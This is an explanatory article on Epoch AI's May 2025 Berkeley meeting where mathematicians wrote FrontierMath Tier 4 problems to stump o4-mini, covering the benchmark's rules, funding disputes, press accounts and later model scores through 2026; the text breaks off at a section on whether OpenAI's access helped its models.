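# The May 2025 FrontierMath meeting in Berkeley, where mathematicians tried to stump o4-mini

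## What FrontierMath was and how the meeting was set up

On 17 and 18 May 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, brought about thirty mathematicians to Berkeley, California, to finish a collection of very hard mathematics problems. They spent the weekend writing problems and trying them on o4-mini, a model OpenAI had released a month earlier, because Epoch AI wanted problems the model could not solve. The meeting was officially called the 2025 FrontierMath Symposium. It became widely known through Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, which reported that the mathematicians were stunned by how much o4-mini could do.

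### The first three tiers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI models, made up of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, each with one answer that a computer can check. The first 300 problems fall into three tiers. In *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch AI describes Tier 1 (20 percent of the problems) as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 (40 percent) as graduate level and Tier 3 (40 percent) as research level. These labels are only approximate. The mathematician Aravind Asok, in his account of the meeting, *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025), likens Tier 1 to olympiad problems. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take several days.

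When Epoch AI first tested language models on the problems in late 2024, the best model solved under 2 percent. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that one of these, o3, had solved more than 25 percent. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that in Epoch AI's own test in April 2025, o3 solved only about 10 percent and o4-mini solved 15 to 19 percent. Scientific American's figure of "around 20 percent" for o4-mini is the top of that range, rounded up. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's score for o3 may have been higher because OpenAI used better software around the model, gave it more computing time, or tested it on an earlier version of the set, which had 180 problems instead of 290.

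People also score low on FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, split into eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 of them. The average team solved 19 percent, while o4-mini solved 22 percent of the same problems. At least one team solved each of 35 percent of the problems, but no single team solved more than 26 percent. The comparison is rough because no team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields, and more time would probably have helped the humans more than the model. Still, Epoch AI concluded that AI would probably pass the human level on the first three tiers before the end of 2025.

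Epoch AI was planning Tier 4 before o4-mini was released, so the tier was not a reaction to that model. Epoch AI announced in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned harder problems. On 1 April, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was discussing a video on Epoch AI's Tier 4 page. The released version of o4-mini is dated 16 April. These dates do not fit Scientific American's account, in which the mathematician Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI found in April that o4-mini could solve a fifth of the questions and then moved on to Tier 4. By the time the mathematicians met, o4-mini was the best-scoring model on FrontierMath.

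Epoch AI wanted Tier 4 to measure how close AI was to doing mathematical research on its own. In *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an Epoch AI interview filmed at the meeting, Ken Ono, one of the judges, said the goal was 50 problems. Epoch AI launched the finished set of 50 in July 2025 and made two of the problems public. The set has had 43 problems since June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

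### Three rules for a problem

Asok reproduces the three rules that Epoch AI gave the participants.

A FrontierMath problem must have a definite answer that a computer can check, such as a large integer, an exact real number written in symbols, or a list of these. In Epoch AI's standard test, the model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. The instructions also ask the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. The great advantage of this answer-only grading is that it is automatic, so no specialist has to read pages of argument to find out whether a model succeeded.

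Checking only the answer also creates the need for the second rule, that problems resist guessing, because a lucky guess scores the same as a solution. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, whereas the correct answer to one public problem from Tiers 1 to 3, as Epoch AI first worded it, was 281,718,171,540. But even a large answer can sometimes be guessed. Buzzard repeats a point from the mathematician Daniel Litt in the Tier 4 video, that it can be much easier to guess the right number than to prove the guess correct. A model might compute a few small cases, find a pattern and extrapolate from it. Epoch AI therefore told authors to be confident that anyone who found the answer, human or AI, had legitimately reasoned through the underlying mathematics.

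The third rule limits computing time. If a solution needs heavy computation, its author must supply scripts that show how to find the answer from standard knowledge of the field, and the scripts together must run in under an hour on standard hardware. Epoch AI can then rerun the solution. The limit also means that when a model fails, the cause is the mathematics rather than a lack of computing power.

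People disagree about how much a test with such rules can measure. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critical essay, compares FrontierMath with the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all integers. It argues that such contests usually require different skills from writing proofs or working as a mathematician. According to the essay, the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in about twelve minutes. The comparison is weaker for Tier 4, where a problem can take an expert weeks. But Asok reports that many participants openly said they would not regard an AI solving their problems as understanding in any real sense.

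The rules also limited what people could write. In research, mathematicians often don't know beforehand whether a problem has a solution, let alone one that a computer can reach in an hour, and learning that a solution exists can make a big difference. Asok reports that most participants therefore saw their task as writing suitable problems, not research problems. One geometer found it quite hard to come up with anything interesting within the constraints. Scientific American writes that o4-mini answered "some of the field's hardest solvable problems". The word "solvable" is important because somebody in the room already had the answer to each of these questions.

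### Who came, and what they were paid

Glazer had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics when Epoch AI hired him in September 2024, and he led the work on the problems. Recruiting authors for Tier 4 went slowly at first. Epoch AI offered mathematicians money for problems, but according to Asok many either did not know the organisation and thought the offer was not credible, or did not care about the money. The meeting was a way to speed things up. Epoch AI advertised it on social media and wrote to some mathematicians directly. Glazer interviewed some of those who were interested, and some had to produce a prospective problem.

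The participants were a more varied group than the "thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians" described in Scientific American. Seewoo Lee, in *What should we do as mathematicians with AI?* (2025), counted 30 to 40 people, probably including one or two graduate students, Lee among them. The vast majority lived in California, many already knew each other, and all were interested enough in AI to apply or accept an invitation. Asok calls them "a rather thin cross-section of mathematicians". Their reactions are good evidence of what informed and curious people thought of o4-mini, but weaker evidence of what the profession thought.

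Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, the public web page for the meeting, lists five judges, each with a field:

- Sergei Gukov of Caltech, topology
- Paata Ivanisvili of the University of California, Irvine, analysis
- Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, number theory
- Igor Pak of UCLA, combinatorics
- Ravi Vakil of Stanford, algebraic geometry

Two of the judges also helped shape public accounts of the weekend. Ono, a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, tried and failed to stump o4-mini with a number theory problem, and the press story centred on that attempt. Vakil was one of five mathematicians who gave Asok input for his much less enthusiastic account.

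Each participant was to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, then strengthen it with colleagues in neighbouring areas. Scientific American says Epoch AI split the thirty into groups of six, while Asok says the groups followed the five fields. Both can be right, since thirty people in groups of six make five groups. If Lee's higher count is correct, though, some groups must have been larger. An OpenAI engineer gave the participants a year's access to ChatGPT Pro, the company's $200-a-month subscription, so they could test their drafts. Lee mostly used o4-mini-high, the version of the model set to reason longest. Ono said the organisers had proposed thinking of the model as "an opponent".

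Epoch AI covered travel and lodging and, according to Asok, paid each participant a $1,500 stipend. The Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) has the participant Yang-Hui He flying home $1,500 richer "after dreaming up a problem that stumped the AI", which makes the same sum sound like a prize. Asok's version is more likely, since it comes from the mathematicians' side and describes a payment to everyone. Scientific American reports a separate reward of $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve, compared with the maximum of $1,000 that authors had earned for a problem in the first three tiers. The judges were also to honour whoever wrote the best problem. On the meeting's web page, Epoch AI listed the criteria for that award as originality, depth of the solution, and how long the judges expected the problem to remain unsolved by AI.

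Authors stood to earn $7,500 for each problem o4-mini failed to solve, so they had good reason to search for whatever it did badly. Problems found this way are not a fair sample of research mathematics, and a low score for o4-mini on them would partly reflect how the authors picked them.

### How secret the meeting was

Scientific American called the gathering "clandestine", and Live Science reprinted the article under the headline *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. According to the article, participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement requiring them to communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The Financial Times adds that the organisers had lunch and dinner brought in, and that He remembered needing a security card to visit the toilets.

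Asok denies that the meeting was secret "in any dramatic or clandestine sense". He says the agreement covered only information about the problems. The public record supports him. Epoch AI had published the date, city, judges and two contact addresses online and advertised for participants, and it filmed at least one interview at the meeting for publication. Attendance was by invitation only, as it is at many academic workshops.

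The problems were secret because a company might otherwise train its next model on text that included a problem and its solution. The model may then repeat the answer without solving anything, which makes the problem useless as a test. Epoch AI had taken similar precautions with the first three tiers. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI told problem writers not to discuss problems by email or work on them in Overleaf and Colab, two online tools for writing and computing. In Berkeley the participants used ChatGPT in its temporary mode, which Lee says was meant to ensure that OpenAI did not cheat.

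### OpenAI's money and OpenAI's access

The last precaution was odd because OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 original problems. OpenAI also had access to the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements.

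Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned of OpenAI's involvement late. Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, and acknowledged its support only on 20 December, the day OpenAI presented o3 and its record score. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract had barred the group from naming its funder until around then, and that it should have negotiated harder: "We own this error". In its formal statement, Epoch AI also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling authors that some AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told only some of them. By then the press had taken up the matter, and *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) described a "benchmarking scandal".

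Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. One of the problem authors replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other commenters worried less about training than about repeated testing. A company that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try many variants of a model and keep the one that scores best, so the test helps it improve its models even if it never trains on the problems. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI's o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. The economist Paul Romer objected that the planned set of 50 problems would not meet that standard, because OpenAI would see the problem statements. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he accused Epoch AI of going "through the motions".

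The people who came to Berkeley in May had more information. The meeting's web page acknowledged OpenAI's financial support and stated that the company had access to FrontierMath except for some problems that Epoch AI held out. The division of Tier 4 problems was also closer to what Romer had asked for. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 non-public problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. Comparing the results of OpenAI's models on the two groups can therefore help show whether they benefit from the company's access, although with so few problems only a large difference would be meaningful.

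## What o4-mini did over the weekend

Most participants arrived in Berkeley with a problem already written, but few knew how hard it would be for an AI model. According to Asok, they spent most of the first day testing these drafts on the models, which solved some of them. Glazer also ran a small survey to see whether the mathematicians could predict which problems had been hard to solve. In an interview Epoch AI filmed five or six hours into the meeting, Ono said they were "not very good at that".

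### Ono's problem

Scientific American reports that by the end of Saturday, Ono was frustrated because o4-mini's skill at mathematics was holding up the group's work. He gave it a problem that he said experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, "a good Ph.D.-level problem", and watched for about ten minutes.

The model displayed its reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem. It spent the first two minutes finding and going through the related literature. Then it wrote that it would first try a simpler "toy" version of the question to learn from it. A few minutes later it wrote that it was ready for the full problem, and five minutes after that it gave an answer, which the article calls correct. It added, "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!" Early on Sunday morning, Ono alerted the other participants on Signal. He told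 the magazine that he had never seen a model reason like that, and that it was "what a scientist does".

Mathematicians often start with a toy version of a problem. To count the arrangements of a hundred objects, they will usually try three or four first to see what determines the count.

Outsiders can't check the story because the problem is unpublished and the article gives neither the answer nor the trace. Readers have to take Ono's word that the answer was right, and the article does not say whether anyone went through the argument behind it. It was also a single attempt, and a second might have failed. Ono told Epoch AI's interviewer that asking a model the same question five times can produce five completely different transcripts.

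It is also unclear how an "open question" could be part of this contest. An open question in mathematics is one that nobody has answered, whereas the authors were supposed to know the answers to their own problems. There are a few ways to make sense of this:

- Ono may have had an unpublished answer, so that the question was open to everyone else.
- The general question may have been open while one particular case was within reach. The model's remark about a "mystery number" suggests that the problem asked for a specific value.
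- Ono may have been able to recognise a right answer without having one beforehand. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved problems, works this way: a computer program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet.

A mixture of the first two is most likely, since it fits both the rules and the phrase "Ph.D.-level". A supervisor gives a doctoral student an unsolved problem that existing methods will probably solve. Solving one in ten minutes is impressive, but much less so than solving a problem on which experts are stuck.

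A problem's author can also be wrong about what the literature contains. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later case in which a model seems to have skipped much of the intended work on a Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the author did not know about. Epoch AI allows models to search the web and look up papers, so this was not cheating. But o4-mini could likewise have found anything from background reading to most of the solution in the two minutes it spent on the literature.

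Ono later described the weekend more mildly in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). He recalled that he could ask o4-mini a research-level problem and it "might not get the right answer", but it said the right things and knew the right papers. He estimated that a beginning graduate student would need three or four months, maybe a year, to hold a conversation at that level. In this account, he was struck more by the model's command of his field than by any one solution.

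### Ten problems that the model could not solve

The mathematicians did eventually find ten questions that defeated o4-mini, according to Scientific American. At $7,500 each, that would come to $75,000 in rewards.

We can't calculate o4-mini's success rate from the ten problems it failed to solve, because the article doesn't say how many the participants tried. The rate would be 50% if they tried twenty problems and 90% if they tried a hundred. They also rewrote problems as they learned what the model could do. Asok reports that the first day's discussions gave them a better sense of what made a problem hard to solve by guessing, and that they eventually settled on problems they thought met the required standard.

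Yang-Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences who was an early user of AI in his subject, was among those impressed. He told Scientific American that o4-mini was doing what a "very, very good graduate student" would do, and more. His comments to the Financial Times explain what he had in mind. The model solved some problems in minutes by writing scripts and using specialist software, and its literature searches turned up obscure but critical papers and coding shortcuts. For comparison, he recalled that in 2022 ChatGPT could not find the tenth digit of seven divided by 13. (The decimal repeats the block 538461 for ever, so the tenth digit is 4.)

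The same mathematician worried that people would trust the model too much. He said that besides proof by induction and proof by contradiction, there is "proof by intimidation", in which a speaker sounds so authoritative that nobody dares to object. He thought o4-mini had mastered it. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* reported that Ono, too, acknowledged that the model's answers might be convincing but wrong. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that terrible mathematicians used to write terribly too, stressing the wrong things, so bad writing was a sign of bad mathematics, whereas AI models write well whether or not they are right.

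### Strengths and failures, field by field

Asok published his account in July 2025, with input from Ben Antieau, Greta Panova, Kyler Siegel, Ravi Vakil and Akshay Venkatesh. He complained that the press coverage lacked "any kind of considered opinion of mathematicians". His account has much more information than Ono's about what the models could and could not do, but no similarly dramatic episode.

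In algebraic geometry, participants found that a model could respond differently depending on whether they used the language of geometry or of commutative rings, and that the wording also affected which related papers it found. The field studies varieties, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations, and mathematicians can describe the same shapes using commutative rings, which are systems of objects that can be added and multiplied. For example, the equation xy = 0 describes the horizontal and vertical axes. A geometer would say that this shape has two pieces, while an algebraist would express the same fact by saying that x and y, as functions on the shape, are each nonzero somewhere but always multiply to zero. Human algebraic geometers switch between the two languages with relative ease.

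This suggests that the models were partly matching vocabulary, so an author might have been able to stump o4-mini by rephrasing a problem without making the mathematics harder.

The models failed most plainly at geometric reasoning, for which participants working in geometry and topology said they showed no aptitude. A topologist who studies knots draws a diagram of a tangled loop, marking which strand passes over the other at each crossing, and then redraws it step by step to see whether the loop comes undone. The models could not make and manipulate simple pictures like this. They could partly compensate by writing Python code that used free programs, such as SnapPy and Regina, to carry out many standard calculations in topology. Topology problems were therefore more likely to stump the models if they required the solver to visualize something rather than do a standard calculation.

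In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, the models applied standard methods well. Asok mentions linear recurrences, which are rules that give each number in a sequence as a fixed combination of earlier ones. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two, and a textbook method turns such a rule into a direct formula. But the models got stuck on problems that needed both several steps and some ingenuity, even when participants gave them the relevant literature or the correct first steps. This failure is the most informative of the three because it can't be explained by the model having missed a paper.

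Asok gives no comparable findings for analysis or for number theory, Ono's field, so his account and Ono's may both be accurate. He says that where the literature on a subject was dense enough, the models could pick out suitable lemmas (small results used to prove larger ones) and produce relevant mathematics, which he calls "certainly impressive". Ono told Physics Today that the model had read all his papers. If Ono's question belonged to an area that he and others had written about for decades, Asok would also expect a model to do well on it.

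### Right answers for the wrong reason

When participants read the traces behind correct answers, they sometimes found that the model had solved a much simpler, related problem instead of the intended one. The question's author had unwittingly written it so that both problems led to the same answer. Asok remarks that such a solution would get a failing grade in an exam.

A well-known puzzle shows how this can happen. You mark some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside the circle. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. The number doubles with each added point up to five, but six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

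If the lines are drawn one at a time, each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. As long as no three lines meet at the same spot, the total is 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. Five points have 10 lines and 5 crossings, which makes 16 regions. Six points have 15 lines and 15 crossings, which makes 31. The first five totals fit a doubling pattern only by coincidence.

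The number of selections someone can make from a set of objects, counting the choice of nothing, starts with the same five numbers. With no objects there is 1 selection, and with one, two, three and four objects there are 2, 4, 8 and 16. But this time the doubling continues forever, because each new object can be either left out of or added to every earlier selection.

Suppose a solver works out the first five cases of both questions, notices the doubling, and answers 32 to each. Answer-only grading gives the solver full marks for the selections question and none for the circle question, although the solver had no sound reasoning for either answer. Asking for a bigger number doesn't help. Thirty objects allow 1,073,741,824 selections, which nobody would hit with a random guess but anyone can reach by continuing to double.

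Ono's story could therefore describe either good mathematics or guessing. o4-mini may have learned a method from the toy version it solved, or it may have simply assumed that the pattern carried over to the full problem. Both would produce the same correct number. A specialist could tell which it did from the trace, but nobody has published the trace.

Tests on other problems differ widely on how often models get lucky like this. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) graded models on inequality problems twice, first on the final answer alone and then on the steps as well. Grok 3 mini got 71.5 percent of the answers right, but only 6 percent when the steps also had to be sound. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5 to 8 percent.

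Newer evidence is more favorable to the models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model fixed it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a calculation error that did not affect the result. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer.

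The two results conflict less than they seem to. A proof with one bad step fails the inequality test's stricter grading, even if the step is easy to fix, and most of the errors in the 24 traces were of that kind. Neither test used the Berkeley problems, so they don't show how many of o4-mini's successes there were lucky. Asok says only that this happened "sometimes".

### Was the model faster than the experts?

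Scientific American also writes that o4-mini took minutes to do what would take a human expert weeks or months. Asok thinks such claims are exaggerated. He points out that calculators routinely add numbers faster than professional mathematicians. Automating complicated algebra is less trivial, but most mathematicians would still consider it far from the core of mathematical discovery.

Nobody at the meeting seems to have timed a human against o4-mini. The closest measurement comes from Epoch AI's MIT competition, where the model, on its medium setting, took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. By that measure the model was two to eight times as fast, far less than the difference between minutes and months. The gap could well be larger on the harder Tier 4 problems, but the human times for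 those are estimates.

The calculator comparison understates what o4-mini can do, because a calculator cannot find an obscure paper or decide to try a simpler case first. Experts spend much of their time on an unfamiliar problem searching and trying things out in this way, and the model probably did save weeks of that work. The saving shrinks if a specialist then has to spend days checking whether a confidently stated answer is right.

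### Who was impressed, and why

Ono, the most quoted witness to o4-mini's abilities, was a judge and a contestant at the meeting. He was also a paid consultant for Epoch AI, whose benchmark the story publicised. Scientific American disclosed the consulting. After the meeting, he took leave from his university to join Axiom Math, a company that develops AI tools for checking proofs, and he holds shares in it. None of this makes his account false.

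His change of mind was also less dramatic than he later described. In 2026 he told Physics Today that he had gone to Berkeley "very skeptical" that AI could be useful for mathematical research. Yet in the interview filmed at the meeting, he said he already used ChatGPT to fill gaps in his knowledge of the literature, and that computers had provided the first hints of formulas he published the year before. He was already enthusiastic before his Saturday-night problem, telling the interviewer that participants' eyes lit up when they tried the model and that they were starting to see it as a copilot.

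The other members of this self-selected audience did not form their opinions independently. Asok notes that stories of problems the models had solved spread from group to group and created "a kind of echo effect". Ono's Signal message could easily have become one of these stories, since it reached everyone at once. If many of the thirty mathematicians were astonished by the same few reports, their shared astonishment is weaker evidence than it sounds.

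The task also encouraged people to think highly of the model. Epoch AI repeatedly told participants to write problems that even future models would find difficult, so when a trace seemed close to a solution, they feared that the next model would finish the job. This is a sensible precaution when designing a test, but it means treating a near miss almost like a success. Asok adds that fluent text can "look about right" to someone who doesn't read closely. He connects this with proof by intimidation, which he considers a habit among mathematicians too. When a colleague of sufficient status announces a solution and mentions the right techniques, he says, others often believe it without going through the details, and such solutions routinely break down under scrutiny.

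Some mathematicians who did not attend were not impressed. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published later in 2025, Kevin Buzzard called the talk of "mathematical genius" far-fetched, because no such system had yet produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know. That objection no longer holds for later models, but it was reasonable for o4-mini, whose reported successes in Berkeley were on problems written to have known answers.

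The press account and Asok's agree on more than their tone suggests. Both say that o4-mini was very good at finding relevant papers and writing useful code, and that it solved some problems specialists had expected to be hard but failed on others. Both warn that it sounded equally confident whether it succeeded or failed. They differ over whether to call what it did reasoning. Ono saw a scientist at work, while Asok saw a powerful search and calculation tool that wrote good prose. Yang-Hui He's view was somewhere in between. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) quotes him telling an audience in Heidelberg that September that AI was doing mathematics "so well without any understanding of mathematics".

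## How AI models have scored on the finished problems

Epoch AI launched the finished Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, almost eight weeks after the meeting, and tested models on the 48 problems it kept private. o4-mini scored highest, with 3 correct answers (6.25 percent). Readers of the headline about AI outsmarting thirty of the world's top mathematicians might have expected a higher score.

### Why o4-mini scored so low

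The score was low partly because of how the problems were selected. Epoch AI paid authors $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. If an author drafts ten problems, o4-mini solves six, and the author submits the other four, the model has solved 60 percent of the drafts but will probably score close to zero when Epoch AI tests it on the submitted problems. The headlines were about the drafts, while the July score covers only the problems left after authors discarded the ones o4-mini could solve.

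Three problems got through this filter. A model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. Scientific American counted only ten problems that the model failed to solve that weekend, so Epoch AI may also have collected many of the 50 outside the meeting.

Tier 4 was hard for every model of the time, so the mathematicians had not only found weaknesses peculiar to o4-mini. At launch, no other company's model had solved a problem that o4-mini failed. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that all models in all runs had solved just three problems between them, the same number that o4-mini solved alone, and that even those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, solved one problem that month, a score of 2 percent, although Epoch AI had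 connection errors on 8 of the 48 problems.

The test conditions were also stricter than in Berkeley, where participants used o4-mini through ChatGPT. The model could search the web there, and participants could reword a question or suggest a first step. In Epoch AI's standard test, the model works alone, with Python and eight mathematical software libraries. These don't include SnapPy or Regina, the topology programs that helped models in Berkeley, and each piece of code has to finish within 30 seconds.

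The models tested in July could also read and write less text per problem than later ones. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because models kept reaching it. This means o4-mini had about 100,000 tokens at launch.

Web search may have mattered less than one would expect. In October 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice, once by hand in the ChatGPT app with web search and once in the standard test. It solved six problems both times, though not the same six. With so few problems, a modest benefit is still possible, but the results make it unlikely that o4-mini would have done well in July with web search.

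### From 3 problems to 19

Scores on the original set, which Epoch AI now calls v1, rose quickly over the next year. A corrected set, v2, replaced it on 12 June 2026, with 41 private problems instead of 48. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | v1 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 9 of 48 (19%) |
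| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | v1 | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | 40 of 41 (98%) |

Google makes Gemini, Anthropic makes Claude, and the other models are OpenAI's.

These are scores from single runs. Epoch AI also counts the problems that some model has solved at least once. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored six in each of two runs but solved eight different problems in total. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) argues that the single-run score is more relevant to people who want to use a model, whereas the count of problems solved at least once is a better guide to what future models will do. If a model can find the right idea even occasionally, a later one will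 probably find it reliably.

According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run. In that run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, plus 4 that no model had solved before, which brought the total to 17. By March 2026, the total had reached 20.

Some of the problem writers looked at the solutions. One of the four newly solved problems was by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, the area in which the Berkeley participants had found models weakest. Hass proposed a harder version, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. Ken Ono, the judge whose Saturday-night problem o4-mini had solved, also had a problem in Tier 4. It was probably a different one, because no model had solved it in Epoch AI's tests before GPT-5.2. Ono reviewed the solution generally favourably but found the explanation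 somewhat lacking in rigour.

Earlier models had solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics. Both solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another author thought models kept failing a problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. The author had to attempt the proof when the question came up in research, and found that the truth was more subtle.

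### The corrections of June 2026

A large part of the rise in scores from 40 percent in spring to 88 percent in summer came from fixing the test.

量子位 reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then audited the whole set, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released v2, which addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 2 are public.

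A faulty problem can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. Epoch AI had already found cases of this in January. Because of a faulty grader on one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had received no credit for correct answers. Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI fixed the error and reran the stronger models, and only two solved the problem. Epoch AI also found that it had misworded one of its public sample problems from the lower tiers. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written.

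Such faults can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 35 percent on v1 (about 17 of 48 problems) and 73 percent on v2 (about 30 of 41).

Removing problems explains little of this increase. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven problems that Epoch AI removed, their removal would have raised its score by 6 points, from 35 percent (17 of 48) to 41 percent (17 of 41).

The 12 corrected problems could explain much more. If all 12 were private, and GPT-5.5 got no credit for them before the correction and full credit afterwards, its new score would be 29 of 41, or 71 percent. Together, the removals and corrections could account for as many as 35 of the 38 points. The remaining gap of one problem is well within the normal variation between runs.

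This is an upper limit, because GPT-5.5 probably didn't solve every corrected problem. For a more cautious estimate, suppose its 17 successes on v1 were all among the 29 private problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, a rate of 59 percent. At the same rate, it would solve 7 of the 12 corrected problems, for a total of 24 of 41. The changes would then explain 23 of the 38 points. The other six problems it solved would need a different explanation, such as a luckier run or different settings.

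The true figure is probably nearer the upper limit. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 itself to search for errors, and a model can most easily spot a wrong answer key when it has worked out the right answer, so the audit was especially likely to find the errors that had lowered GPT-5.5's score.

The same calculation raises o4-mini's score only slightly. If its three successes were all on the 29 unchanged problems, it solved about 10 percent of them. At that rate it would solve one of the 12 corrected problems and end up with 4 of 41, still about 10 percent. Wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score much more than a weak one's, because the weak model would usually have failed those problems anyway. So o4-mini's poor result in July 2025 mostly reflected its ability, but the scores of about 40 percent in spring 2026 badly understated what the models of that time could do.

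If an author in Berkeley had the wrong answer to a problem, a correct answer from o4-mini would have looked wrong, and the problem would have seemed to qualify for the $7,500. Nobody has published how many of the faulty problems came from that weekend. If the ten that defeated o4-mini had the same error rate as Tier 4 as a whole, about four were faulty. This is only a guess, and some of the faults may not have affected the answer.

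### The last unsolved problem

On v2, scores soon approached the maximum. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0 percent, Claude Fable 5 at 87.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6 percent. The Next Web (2026) reported the GPT-6 Astra score on 4 September. 量子位 puts Claude Fable 5 at 90.2 percent, a difference of one correct answer on the 41-problem set (37 instead of 36).

GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6 percent means it solved 40 of 41 problems. It solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and the one it missed in the scored run was one that some model had solved in another run. By 12 September, 量子位 reported, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the tier can no longer tell them apart. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Burnham of Epoch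 AI calls it the "end of one era, start of another".

The last problem was also by Pantone. According to 量子位, Pantone said models had previously always found numerical shortcuts, but this time the solution was quite close to the intended one. This is better evidence than the score alone, because the grader checks only the final answer, while Pantone had compared the arguments. Pantone added that by then it was hard to be surprised.

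Within weeks, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in late September, scored 100 percent. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost less than a quarter as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad set of tests. Unsolved problems remained much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent on 68 of them.

### Did OpenAI's access help its models?

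OpenAI's models have most of the record scores, and OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private v1 problems. If that access helped its models, they should score higher on those 28 than on the 20 held-out problems.

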